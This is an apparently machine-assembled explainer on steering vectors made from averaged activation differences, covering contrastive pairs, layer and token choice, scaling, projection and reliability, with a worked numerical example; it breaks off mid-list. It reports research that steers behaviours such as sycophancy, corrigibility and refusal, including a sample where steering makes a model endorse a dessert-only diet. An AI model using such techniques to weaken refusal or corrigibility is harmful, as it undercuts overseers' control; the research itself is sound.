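# Steering vectors from averaged activation differences: how they are built, why they are noisy, and what they can control

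## What is a steering vector, and where did the idea come from?

A steering vector is a list of numbers that changes a language model's output when added to the model's internal state as it runs. The prompt and the model's weights (the numbers set during training) stay the same. The most common way to make a steering vector is to run the model on examples that show some behaviour and examples that don't, average the internal states in each group, and subtract one average from the other.

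Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built a vector of this kind for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They tested it on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, with a question that proposed eating only dessert at every meal. When they added twice the vector, the model called this a great idea. When they subtracted twice the vector, keeping the weights and question the same, it answered that desserts are high in sugar and fat and that a balanced diet matters. The vector is an estimate from a finite and imperfect set of examples, so how far anyone can rely on it depends on how good that estimate is.

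### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens and gives each one an ID number. In an example from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), "cat" becomes 1777. A lookup table then turns each ID into a vector. This vector has 768 entries in the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and 1,600 in the largest, GPT-2-XL.

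The vector passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small ordinary neural network, which processes each token on its own. Each part takes the token's current vector as input and adds its output to it. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a running sum, in which the vector leaving a layer equals the vector entering it plus whatever the layer computed. This running vector is called the residual stream, and steering researchers usually cite *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) for it. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text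 and repeats the process.

An activation is the vector that a model computes for one token at one layer. A model with 32 layers reading a prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,200 of them. Steering replaces the activation x at a chosen layer with x + αv, where v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength, a number chosen by hand. All later layers then compute from the shifted activation.

Research on steering vectors often depends on whether two vectors point the same way. The standard measure is cosine similarity, which is the sum of the vectors' entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length 5, and their products add up to 12 + 12 = 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96, which means they point in nearly the same direction. The cosine similarity of (3, 4) and (−4, 3) is 0 because they are at a right angle. For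 (3, 4) and (−3, −4), which point in opposite directions, it is −1, and for (3, 4) and (6, 8) it is 1, because length doesn't affect the result. Small values can mean more in high dimensions than they do in two. Two random directions in GPT-2-XL's 1,600 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.025 in size (one over the square root of 1,600), so a value of 0.1 is far more than chance would produce.

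### Features as directions

Adding a fixed vector halfway through a model's computation could simply break it. The usual reason to expect a useful effect is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) popularized the hypothesis in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They describe a feature as a property of the input, such as being written in French. Each feature has its own direction, and an activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. They argued that networks should end up this way because most of their arithmetic is linear, and a neuron can pick out a feature stored along a direction in a single step, while a feature stored nonlinearly would take several layers to recover.

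If that is right, adding a multiple of one feature's direction strengthens that feature and leaves the others mostly unchanged. Adding a vector also fits the architecture, because every layer already works by adding a vector to the residual stream.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. Counterexamples such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, have refuted the strong version. Steering can still work if only the weak version is true, provided the target behaviour is one of the features that have a direction. They object that the weak version is very hard to refute, and that a large share of papers assume it to justify their tools without testing it. The best-known theoretical results also cover only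 a model's last layer, whereas steering tends to work best in the middle layers.

Whether a linear probe can find a feature also depends on how the feature is defined. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to activations, reached only 62–75% accuracy at distinguishing white pieces from black. When the probes instead distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's, accuracy at one layer rose to 99%. The model did encode the pieces linearly, but according to whose turn it was.

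A model presumably needs many more features than it has dimensions. The superposition hypothesis is that it fits them in by storing them along overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network with five features and two dimensions. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network learned to arrange all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, so a feature at full strength also produces a reading of about a third for each neighbour, which is called interference. Interference does little harm if features seldom occur together, because a nonlinear step filters out small false readings.

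High-dimensional spaces can hold many more features than the pentagon suggests, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that exponentially many features fit even if a linear operation must be able to read each one back. The limit is on how many features can be present at once. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report that the width required for a single linear readout grows nearly as the square of that number.

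Superposition helps steering because it lets a model with a few thousand dimensions have a separate direction for a very large number of concepts, perhaps including sycophancy. It also complicates steering, because pushing along one direction also pushes slightly along every direction that overlaps it. If the push is strong enough, it may cause more interference than the network can filter out.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that separates features held in superposition by rewriting an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) describes how an encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix and sets most of the results to zero. A decoder then uses the remaining numbers as weights on dictionary directions, whose weighted sum should come close to the original activation. Researchers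 name each dictionary entry by looking at the texts on which it is active. The best-known entry stands for the Golden Gate Bridge; when researchers increased its activation in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's output shifted towards the bridge. However, Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, so a good score does not establish that the dictionary contains the features the model uses.

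### From word arithmetic to averaged contrast pairs

The idea of doing arithmetic on meanings predates the transformer. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013), Mikolov, Yih and Zweig found that each relationship between words had a characteristic offset in the word vectors of a small neural language model. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) gives the best-known example, in which subtracting the vector for "Man" from "King" and adding "Woman" produces a vector whose nearest word is "Queen". The regularity was uneven, and Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, solved 75% of the problems on one analogy test but under 30% on a larger one. Researchers working on image generators found similar offsets, including a direction that corresponded to smiling.

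Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, applied the idea inside a language model. They looked for a vector that would make the small GPT-2 produce one particular sentence. They started with random numbers and adjusted them by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, to make the sentence as probable as they could while the model itself stayed frozen. When they added such a vector at a middle layer, the model reproduced the target sentence almost perfectly.

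The same paper includes an early use of a difference of means. Subramani and colleagues averaged the vectors of 100 negative restaurant reviews, subtracted the average for 100 positive ones, and added the result to the vector of a new sentence. Multiplying the difference by 2 turned "the taste is excellent!" into "the taste is unpleasant", while multiplying it by 1.5 produced a loop of the words "bitter" and "taste". However, they had found each vector in these averages by optimisation, with a separate run of gradient descent.

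Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, built steering vectors without optimisation. Their method, Activation Addition, runs the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", records the activations at a chosen layer and subtracts one set from the other. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, and the model with the love vector continued with "you are so beautiful". With a vector made from the word "weddings" and a blank space, GPT-2-XL mentioned weddings in over 90% of completions at the best layer, against about 2% without it. Turner and colleagues also claimed to beat the best existing methods at reducing toxic text, but withdrew the claim in a later version after stronger methods appeared.

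Li and colleagues independently developed a similar technique to make models more truthful. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and shifted the outputs of selected attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention) rather than the residual stream, the usual site. They also compared several directions, each at its own best strength, on a score that multiplies truthfulness by informativeness. The unsteered LLaMA-7B scored 30.5%. A random direction gave 31.2%, the direction learned by a linear probe gave 34.8%, and the difference of means, which is the vector from the mean activation for false answers to the mean for true ones, gave 42.3%. Because the random direction barely raised the score, the gain from the difference of means did not come merely from disturbing the model.

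In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) brought such work together into a programme for reading concepts from activations and controlling them. Like Turner and colleagues, they took differences between paired inputs, but they used several pairs and kept the first principal component, the direction along which those differences vary most. They also noted that every fixed vector has the weakness of pushing all inputs the same way, regardless of content. As an alternative, they computed a new difference for each input by running it under two opposed prompts. This worked much better but required extra passes through the model each time.

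Contrastive Activation Addition, the method of Panickssery and colleagues, combined earlier ideas in the form that most later studies use or criticise. (The conference version lists the first author under another surname, so the paper is also cited as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024).) Each contrast pair consists of two copies of a multiple-choice question, one followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other by the letter of the alternative. The researchers take the difference between the two versions' activations at the answer letter and average it over hundreds of pairs.

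Averaging was meant to remove the incidental differences that a single subtraction keeps. "Love" and "Hate" differ in sentiment, but they also differ in frequency and in the words that usually appear near them, and subtracting one from the other keeps all of these differences. Panickssery and colleagues wrote that the single-pair method did not work consistently across behaviours and was sensitive to the choice of prompts. Over hundreds of varied pairs, incidental differences that point in unrelated directions should largely cancel, while the behaviour remains because it is present in every pair. However, averaging also keeps any other difference that recurs across the pairs.

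### Compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting changes the input. It needs no access to the model's internals, but the instructions take up room in the context and the model must process them each time. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, which requires computing gradients and holding them in memory. Steering changes the activations, which users of commercial interfaces normally can't access, but one can vary its strength continuously, or reverse it, without retraining the model.

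A steering vector adds almost no computation when the model runs. Li and colleagues point out that a constant vector added at every token can be written into the model's bias terms, the constants that each layer already adds. A steering vector applied at every token therefore amounts to a very small, very restricted fine-tune. Making the vector is also quick. Panickssery and colleagues needed under five minutes on one graphics processor, compared with ten minutes on two for fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 1,000 examples. This saves only minutes at that scale, but the saving should matter more for larger models and for people who want to try dozens of behaviours.

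Steering vectors have had mixed results compared with prompting and fine-tuning. In multiple-choice tests on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the vector alone moved the model further towards the target than an instruction in the system prompt did for four of seven behaviours. Adding the vector to the instruction helped for five. Corrigibility, here a willingness to accept changes to oneself, rose from 0.79 with the instruction to 0.93 with both, while sycophancy fell slightly, from 0.67 to 0.63. In Li and colleagues' test on truthfulness, a prompt containing worked examples scored 49.5%, steering 43.5% and fine-tuning 36.1%, while the prompt and the vector together reached 51.4%. Although steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, it disturbed predictions on ordinary web text far more than fine-tuning did, but the fine-tuning run had mixed in such text to prevent this.

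All of these comparisons use the vector as given, but an averaged difference can fail to capture the intended behaviour for four reasons. The first is sampling error, the random variation that remains after averaging a finite number of examples, which shrinks as more are added. The second is wrong labels, which put examples in the wrong group and contaminate both averages. The third is a confound, a feature such as topic, style or length that differs between the groups along with the behaviour. Adding more examples doesn't remove it from the vector. Finally, the behaviour may have no single direction in the model, in which case, as Braun argues, adding one fixed vector is too simple to capture it.

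## How is the vector computed from averaged differences?

The first step is to write contrast pairs. Braun's example for myopic reward, a preference for smaller rewards that come sooner, offers a choice between (A) 100 dollars in a week and (B) 10 dollars now. One copy of the question ends in "(B", the myopic answer, and the other ends in "(A". Braun used 250 such pairs per vector, and Panickssery and colleagues used between 290 and 1,000, depending on the behaviour. They also found that activations always separate by answer letter, whatever the question. If the myopic option were always B, the vector would encode the letter as well as the behaviour, so each letter should stand for the behaviour about half the time.

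Other researchers build pairs from templates or from the model's own writing. *Dialz* (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2025), a software toolkit for steering, puts "Act as if you are extremely" before two opposed phrases, such as "filled with love" and "filled with hate", and typically combines them with 100 to 500 sentences. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which steers altruism, a second model rated each response from 0 to 100. A pair stayed in the data only if the altruistic response scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50. This removes failed pairs but can keep pairs whose scores barely differ, such as 51 and 49.

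The model then reads each text in a separate run, and the researcher saves its activation at one chosen layer and token. Call these activations aᵢ⁺ for the positive half of pair i and aᵢ⁻ for the negative half. With N pairs, the two group means are

μ⁺ = (a₁⁺ + a₂⁺ + … + a_N⁺) / N

μ⁻ = (a₁⁻ + a₂⁻ + … + a_N⁻) / N

and the steering vector is their difference:

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Steering then changes an activation x to x + αv, where α is the steering strength. At α = 1, the shift equals the difference between the two groups' means, so an activation at the negative mean would move to the positive mean.

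### Pairing does not change the vector

Panickssery and colleagues write the formula as an average of paired differences. This gives the same vector, because a sum of differences equals the difference of the sums:

(1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻) = (1/N) Σ aᵢ⁺ − (1/N) Σ aᵢ⁻ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The right-hand side does not depend on how the examples are paired, so shuffling the negatives and pairing them again at random gives exactly the same v. The mean of the differences and the difference of the two centroids (group means) are therefore the same vector when computed on the same examples, although *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists them as separate methods.

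Averaging the paired differences gives the same vector v as subtracting the two means if each example appears exactly once. Hiramatsu and colleagues match each positive activation with the most similar negative one, so the same negative can appear in several pairs. Averaging those differences would give the reused negatives extra weight, and the result could differ from v. The team uses these pairs to train a sparse autoencoder and computes the ordinary steering vector from the unpaired means.

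### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model's activations have only three entries, and four myopic-reward questions give the following values.

| Question | Myopic answer | Patient answer | Difference | Cosine similarity with v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 5, 3) | (1, 4, 0) | (4, 1, 3) | 0.98 |
| 2 | (9, 3, 4) | (6, 1, 2) | (3, 2, 2) | 0.97 |
| 3 | (5, 2, 9) | (2, 0, 5) | (3, 2, 4) | 0.99 |
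| 4 | (1, 6, 0) | (3, 7, 1) | (−2, −1, −1) | −0.95 |
| Mean | (5, 4, 4) | (3, 3, 2) | (2, 1, 2) | 0.50 |

Subtracting the means gives v = (5, 4, 4) − (3, 3, 2) = (2, 1, 2), which is also the mean of the difference column. The length of v is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3.

The difference for question 4 points in a direction nearly opposite to v. Including it makes v shorter but barely changes its direction, because the other three differences outweigh it. Without question 4, v would be about (3.3, 1.7, 3.0), with a length of 4.8. The directional agreement is the mean of the last column, 0.50.

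If we instead pair the myopic answers to questions 1, 2, 3 and 4 with the patient answers to questions 2, 3, 4 and 1, the differences become (−1, 4, 1), (7, 3, −1), (2, −5, 8) and (0, 2, 0). They still average to (2, 1, 2), but the directional agreement falls from 0.50 to 0.45. All four differences now have a positive cosine similarity with v, so we can no longer see that the original difference for question 4 had a negative one. Braun points out that directional agreement depends on the pairing even though the vector doesn't, so anyone who uses this measure has to keep the original pairs.

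Suppose we want to steer the model on a new prompt that produces the activation (4, 8, 1). Adding v once gives (6, 9, 3), adding it twice gives (8, 10, 5), and subtracting it gives (2, 7, −1). An activation's position along the steering direction is its dot product with v divided by the length of v. Adding v once raises this position from 18/3 = 6 to 27/3 = 9. On the same scale, the patient group's mean is at 4.3 and the myopic group's is at 7.3.

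On question 4, the same addition moves the patient activation farther from the myopic one. The patient activation goes from (3, 7, 1) to (5, 8, 3), and its distance from the myopic activation, (1, 6, 0), grows from 2.4 to 5.4.

### Why matched pairs still help

Pairing doesn't change the arithmetic, so any benefit must come from the choice of examples. Suppose an activation is roughly the sum of a part due to the question and a part due to the answer. If both halves of each pair contain the same question, the question part contributes equally to both means and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If the positive and negative examples used different questions, the question parts would cancel only approximately.

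Statistics gives the size of the benefit. Take one entry of the activation, with variance σ² in each group and a correlation of ρ between the two halves of a pair. The variance of that entry in the steering vector is then

2σ²(1 − ρ) / N

The correlation ρ is zero for unrelated examples. If ρ is 0.9 for matched halves, matching cuts the variance to a tenth, the same reduction as collecting ten times as many unmatched examples.

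In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested a strict form of matching. To make a model mention dogs, for instance, they wrote prompts with an instruction, three sample answers about dogs, a new question, and an answer that stopped just before the word "dog". The matched negative kept only the new question and the unfinished answer. On two of three models, the activations for the two versions were very similar (cosine similarities of 0.77 and 0.82), so the shared question and unfinished answer accounted for much of each activation. The similarity on the third model was 0.55.

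Subtracting the matched version made steering much more successful. On Gemma 2 9B, Google's open-weight model, the mean of the positive activations alone steered successfully 29% of the time. Subtracting ordinary negative examples raised this to 60%, and subtracting the matched versions raised it to 86%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the three rates were 17%, 35% and 55%. A response counted as a success if a judge model rated it as both showing the target and readable. Ye and colleagues report the best result over many layers and strengths, so the rates are somewhat inflated, but every kind of vector had the same advantage.

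### Which token to read

Ye and colleagues also compared places to record the activation. They used three models and 20 targets, including everyday topics, writing styles, refusal and nonsense answers. The table shows the average success rates.

| Text that the model reads | Last token | Mean over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for the behaviour | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
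| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

Steering worked best with activations recorded at the end of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, before the model had written anything. It worked worst with activations from text that already displayed the behaviour, when that text was used on its own. Ye and colleagues conclude that the best activations for steering come from just before the model produces the behaviour, and that later ones largely reflect what the text already contains. A test with simple word tasks, such as giving antonyms, supports this, since vectors recorded just before the answer steered far better than averages over text that included the answer. However, the rates in the table are averages over several ways of computing a vector, only one of which is the difference of means.

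The multiple-choice format may be consistent with these results, even though it takes its activation from an answer letter. The letter comes at the beginning of an answer, whereas the last token of "prompt and answer" in the table comes at the end of one. Panickssery and colleagues found that Llama 2, once it had a letter, typically went on to justify that choice. At the letter, then, the model is also about to show the behaviour, which may be why the format works.

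Some evidence favours averaging across the response. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), which steers the values that a model expresses, a vector averaged over all response tokens worked better than vectors from only the first, middle or final five tokens. This doesn't contradict Ye and colleagues, because the experiment compared only positions inside the response. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) compared the mean with the last token for vectors that switch a model between languages, and the mean worked better. The paper's explanation is that every part of a text carries information about its language, whereas the last token may be a punctuation mark. It seems that averaging works better for properties of a whole text and that a single token works better for a choice made at one point.

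Methods also differ in how they average over tokens. Hiramatsu and colleagues pool the tokens of all responses, so a response of 200 tokens counts four times as much as one of 50. *Persona Vectors in Games* averages within each response first, then across responses, which gives all responses equal weight.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, studied models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They used GPT-4o to mark passages in which the reasoning backtracked, expressed uncertainty or tested an example. For each kind of passage, they averaged the activations of the token just before the passage and up to ten tokens of the passage itself.

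It is easy to choose the wrong token, and the mistake can go unnoticed. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), the token at a fixed position was often padding or an end-of-text marker, so the researchers switched to the parenthesis that closes the answer letter. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports that the choice of token had a very large effect across 512 concepts, and proposes using the model's attention pattern to choose a token separately at each layer.

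### Which layer to use

Most researchers choose which layer to use by testing several. Panickssery and colleagues computed a vector at every layer of Llama 2, added and subtracted each one, and compared the effects on 50 test questions. In the 7-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers, layer 13 and its neighbours worked best.

They also found reasons to expect the middle layers to work well. When they plotted the activations in two dimensions, examples with and without the behaviour began to form separate clusters only about a third of the way through the network. For refusal, the clusters appeared abruptly between layers 9 and 10. The layer-13 vector lost most of its effect when they added it at about layer 17 or later, perhaps because the model had already used the relevant information before those layers.

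The best depth differs between models. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, searched every layer of four models, then tried nine strengths in the nine layers around the best one. The selected layers were 35–52% of the way through two Llama models and one Mistral model, but 63–70% of the way through Qwen2.5 7B. A layer number copied from a study of Llama 2 may therefore be a poor choice for another model.

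Searching for the best layer can also inflate the results, because the chosen layer may have scored well partly by chance. Panickssery and colleagues searched for the layer on the same 50 held-out questions per behaviour that they used to measure the steering effect. Raj used separate sets of questions to build the vectors, select the settings and test the chosen settings. The probability of the target answer rose by an average of 0.125 on the selection questions and 0.124 on the test questions, so chance contributed very little to the increase Raj measured during selection.

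Venhoff and colleagues avoided a full search by using gradients to estimate how much adding the vector at each layer would change the model's next-token predictions. They excluded early layers whose vectors correlated strongly with the token embeddings (the vectors from the initial lookup table), since such vectors mostly reflect particular words. *TopoSteer* (2026) uses even less compute because it ranks layers by the geometry of the activation differences already saved for building the vectors, without any trial steering. *Where to Steer* (2026) trains a small predictor to choose a layer for each prompt. Others steer several layers at once, as Siddique and colleagues do with layers 10 to 19 of a Mistral model.

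### What to subtract

The negative examples usually show the opposite behaviour, but some behaviours have no obvious opposite. Backtracking is one, and Venhoff and colleagues instead subtracted the mean over their whole dataset, including the examples that backtrack. This sounds as if it would weaken the contrast, but it only shortens the vector. If a fraction p of the data shows the behaviour, and both means weight examples the same way, the overall mean is pμ⁺ + (1 − p)μ⁻, and

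μ⁺ − [pμ⁺ + (1 − p)μ⁻] = (1 − p)(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

The direction is the same as before. With p = 0.1 the vector is a tenth shorter, which a higher steering strength can offset. But μ⁻ here is the mean of everything else in the dataset, so the vector depends on what that includes.

A further option is to subtract the mean of ordinary text. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) starts from the observation that a model's activations typically lie to one side of zero, shifted in a direction common to all text. The mean of the positive examples includes that shift, which has nothing to do with the behaviour. Subtracting a general mean removes it:

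v = μ⁺ − μ_general

*Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) computed the general mean from a sample of GPT-2's training data. With this method, a researcher needs only examples of the desired behaviour. It helped at the best layer of GPT-J, an older open model, but not at every layer.

Hiramatsu and colleagues similarly used neutral text. To isolate medical content, they took activations on questions and answers about medical research and subtracted activations on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses. This should cancel what all assistant responses have in common, but the form of the questions and the length of the answers may be confounds. Using opposite answers to the same question avoids most of these confounds, but the resulting vector mixes movement towards one behaviour with movement away from another.

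### How hard to push

A raw difference of means has a natural scale, since α = 1 moves an activation by the difference between the two groups' means. But the size of that difference varies across behaviours, so the same α moves activations further for some behaviours than for others. Panickssery and colleagues therefore rescaled their vectors to the same length for all behaviours. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) sets every length to 1, so that α alone determines how far an activation moves.

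Rescaling the vector to unit length removes the effect of disagreement among the examples on its length. In the worked example, the disagreement on question 4 shortened the vector from 4.8 to 3, so adding the raw vector changes the activations less than it would if the examples agreed. After rescaling, a vector made from conflicting examples changes the activations as much as one made from examples that agree.

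Equal lengths still don't make strengths comparable between layers, because the activations themselves grow roughly exponentially as they pass through the network. A push that is large at layer 5 may be trivial at layer 30. Panickssery and colleagues left this growth in place and acknowledge that it could have skewed their search for the best layer. Raj reports the strength relative to the activations:

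η = |α| · m / r

Here m is the length of the vectors at that layer and r is the average length of an unsteered activation. In the worked example, the activation (4, 8, 1) has length 9. If 9 were the average length, adding v once would give η = 3/9, meaning the added vector is one third as long as the activation.

Other studies build this ratio into the vector. Venhoff and colleagues make the vector as long as the mean activation. Hiramatsu and colleagues set its length to a chosen multiple of the average length of the negative activations. The mean of a set of activations can't be longer than their average length, and it is shorter when they point in different directions. A strength of 1 can therefore add a shorter vector under the first rule than under the second.

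Raj chose the strength α with the largest effect among those that kept the loss of accuracy on three general benchmarks within a limit. The chosen strength was zero in 32 of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction when the limit was one percentage point, but in only one when it was three points. The stricter limit produced so many zeros partly because the rule used a cautious statistical bound on the loss, which can exclude a strength that does no real damage.

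### Which tokens to steer

Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token after the user's prompt. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) adds it at the final token on each generation step. These are nearly the same in practice, because each new token is the final one when the model processes it, and the software normally stores the results for earlier tokens instead of recomputing them. Steering the prompt as well is a bigger change. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, steering the worked examples in the prompt gave the highest average accuracy on a multilingual mathematics test, although the best position varied by language. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that steering fewer, better-chosen tokens might allow stronger steering before the text deteriorates, but they did not test this.

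### Adding a direction or projecting it out

The same vector can also serve to remove a direction from an activation. Projecting out v means subtracting whatever part of the activation lies along it:

x′ = x − (x · v / ‖v‖²) v

where x · v is the dot product and ‖v‖ is the length of v. For the activation (4, 8, 1) in the worked example, x · v is 18 and ‖v‖² is 9, so the operation subtracts 2v = (4, 2, 4) and leaves (0, 6, −3).

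Adding v shifts every activation by the same amount and preserves the differences between inputs. Projecting out v removes each activation's component along v, which differs between inputs, and leaves all of them at zero along that direction. Projection needs no steering strength, and the length and sign of v don't affect the result, but an error in its direction does.

Ye and colleagues applied this formula to steering vectors averaged over prompts and answers, projecting out a direction recorded just before the answer. The success rate on Gemma fell from 0.521 to 0.305, which suggests that the averaged vectors worked partly because they contained this direction.

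Projecting out a direction may not produce an ordinary activation without the behaviour. In the worked example, the patient answers average 4.3 along v, but projection sets every activation's component along v to zero, which is further from the myopic group than a typical patient answer is. The same problem arises with real activations because they are not centred on zero either.

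## How reliably do these vectors change behaviour?

In multiple-choice tests, adding a difference of means usually moves a model towards the intended behaviour on average, but it has the opposite effect on many individual questions. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 behaviours on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, and found that steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the questions.

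### Measuring the effect

Before a language model produces probabilities, it gives every token a raw score, or logit. In a multiple-choice test, researchers compare the logits of two answer tokens, such as "A" and "B", one of which stands for the target behaviour:

m = logit(target answer) − logit(other answer)

If the model can choose only between these two, the probability of the target answer is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), so m = 0 means even odds. The effect of steering on one question is the change in this logit difference:

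Δm = m(with steering) − m(without steering)

As an invented example, suppose steering raises m from −1 to 0.5 on one question. The probability of the target answer rises from 27% to 62%, so the model now prefers that answer. On another question, m falls from 4 to 3. The probability falls only from 98% to 95%, and the model still prefers the target answer, but the question counts as anti-steerable because steering moved the model away from the intended behaviour.

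The fraction of anti-steerable examples includes small reversals as well as large ones, and most of these reversals may not change the chosen answer. A vector with no systematic effect would push roughly half the questions each way, so about 50% of the examples would be anti-steerable.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, combined the results at several strengths into one number. They measured m at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope of this line is the steerability. Because the strengths are symmetric around zero, it equals

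s = Σ αⱼ m(αⱼ) / Σ αⱼ²

where αⱼ is one of the seven strengths and the denominator is 7. If m rises in equal steps from −3 to 3, for example, the slope is 2. A negative slope means that the vector has the opposite of the intended effect. Tan and colleagues call an example anti-steerable if its slope is negative, whereas Braun and colleagues look at the sign of Δm, mostly at a strength of 1, so the fractions in the two papers aren't exactly comparable.

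A straight line can also be a poor summary of how behaviour changes with steering strength. If adding the vector and subtracting it both strengthen the behaviour by the same amount, the slope is zero even though steering has an effect. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, built a more extreme case, a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt found this vector by gradient descent, so the result doesn't show that averaged differences behave the same way, but it is still a good reason to test every strength one intends to use.

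### Variation between questions and between behaviours

Tan and colleagues were the first to analyse how the effect of a steering vector varies from one question to the next. They used 40 datasets, most of them made up of questions that a language model had written about the personality, opinions and goals of AI assistants. They built each vector from 40% of a dataset, used another 10% to choose the layer, and tested on the remaining half. They ran the experiments on the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B.

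For some behaviours, including one form of corrigibility, the slopes for individual questions clustered around a single positive value, though with a wide spread. For others, including myopic reward, the slopes formed two clusters, one of which was negative for some behaviours. In several datasets, almost half of the questions were anti-steerable. The average effect on such a dataset may be small and positive, which describes neither cluster well.

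Some of this variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues randomised which letter, or which of "Yes" and "No", stood for the behaviour, but the vectors still worked better when the target answer was one particular letter or word, which varied by dataset. The corrigibility vector worked better when the target answer was "B", and a vector for self-awareness worked better when it was "A". The format explained much of the variation between questions on some datasets, but on others most of the variation remained unexplained. Correcting for a model's ordinary preference for one letter would not remove this bias, because that preference affects the starting value of m, while the bias affects how far steering moves it.

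Braun and colleagues tested whether a different kind of training prompt would make steering more reliable. They compared seven kinds, each a different combination of three elements: an answer already attached to the question, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. For each behaviour and each kind of prompt, they built a vector and tested it on 500 questions, always in the same format.

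All seven kinds of prompt raised the average logit difference, and none was clearly better than the rest. With the same model, layer and number of training examples, the fraction of anti-steerable examples ranged from 3% for the best dataset to 50% for the worst, so a vector can be very reliable for one behaviour and no better than chance for another.

Vectors built from the same questions but with different kinds of prompt differed much more than their effects did. The cosine similarity between two such vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind of prompt were generally hard to steer with the others. Two properties of the training activations, directional agreement and separability (d′), were the best predictors of steering success.

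### Changed prompts and topics

Tan and colleagues tested whether vectors still work when the prompt changes. They added text encouraging or discouraging the behaviour to the system prompt or the user's message, then steered with a vector built without that text. Behaviours that had been easy to steer mostly remained so. The rank correlation between steerability before and after the change was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, where 1 would mean that the behaviours stayed in the same order.

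Rank correlation can be high even when the vectors lose much of their effect, because halving every effect leaves their order unchanged. Average steerability did fall when the prompt changed, particularly for Qwen. The vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the two prompts. This relationship was weak but inconvenient, since people often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

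Raj changed the topic instead, building sycophancy vectors from questions about either politics or research on language processing and testing each on the other topic. The effect had the intended sign in 14 of 16 combinations of model, topic and steering direction, but was statistically distinguishable from zero in only nine. The vector clearly worked on its own topic in nine combinations as well, and in those the median effect on the new topic was 46.5% as large.

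### Different models

The easiest behaviours to steer on Llama 2 were usually also among the easiest on Qwen 1.5. Tan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two models and concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. But two models are a small sample, and a rank correlation only compares the order of the behaviours.

The broadest comparison of models is by Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, who tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. They did not test difference-of-means vectors. Their three methods were:

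- Function vectors, which add up the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that contain worked examples. The sum is then added to the residual stream.
- Task vectors, which are activations copied from a prompt with worked examples. They replace the activation on a new prompt.
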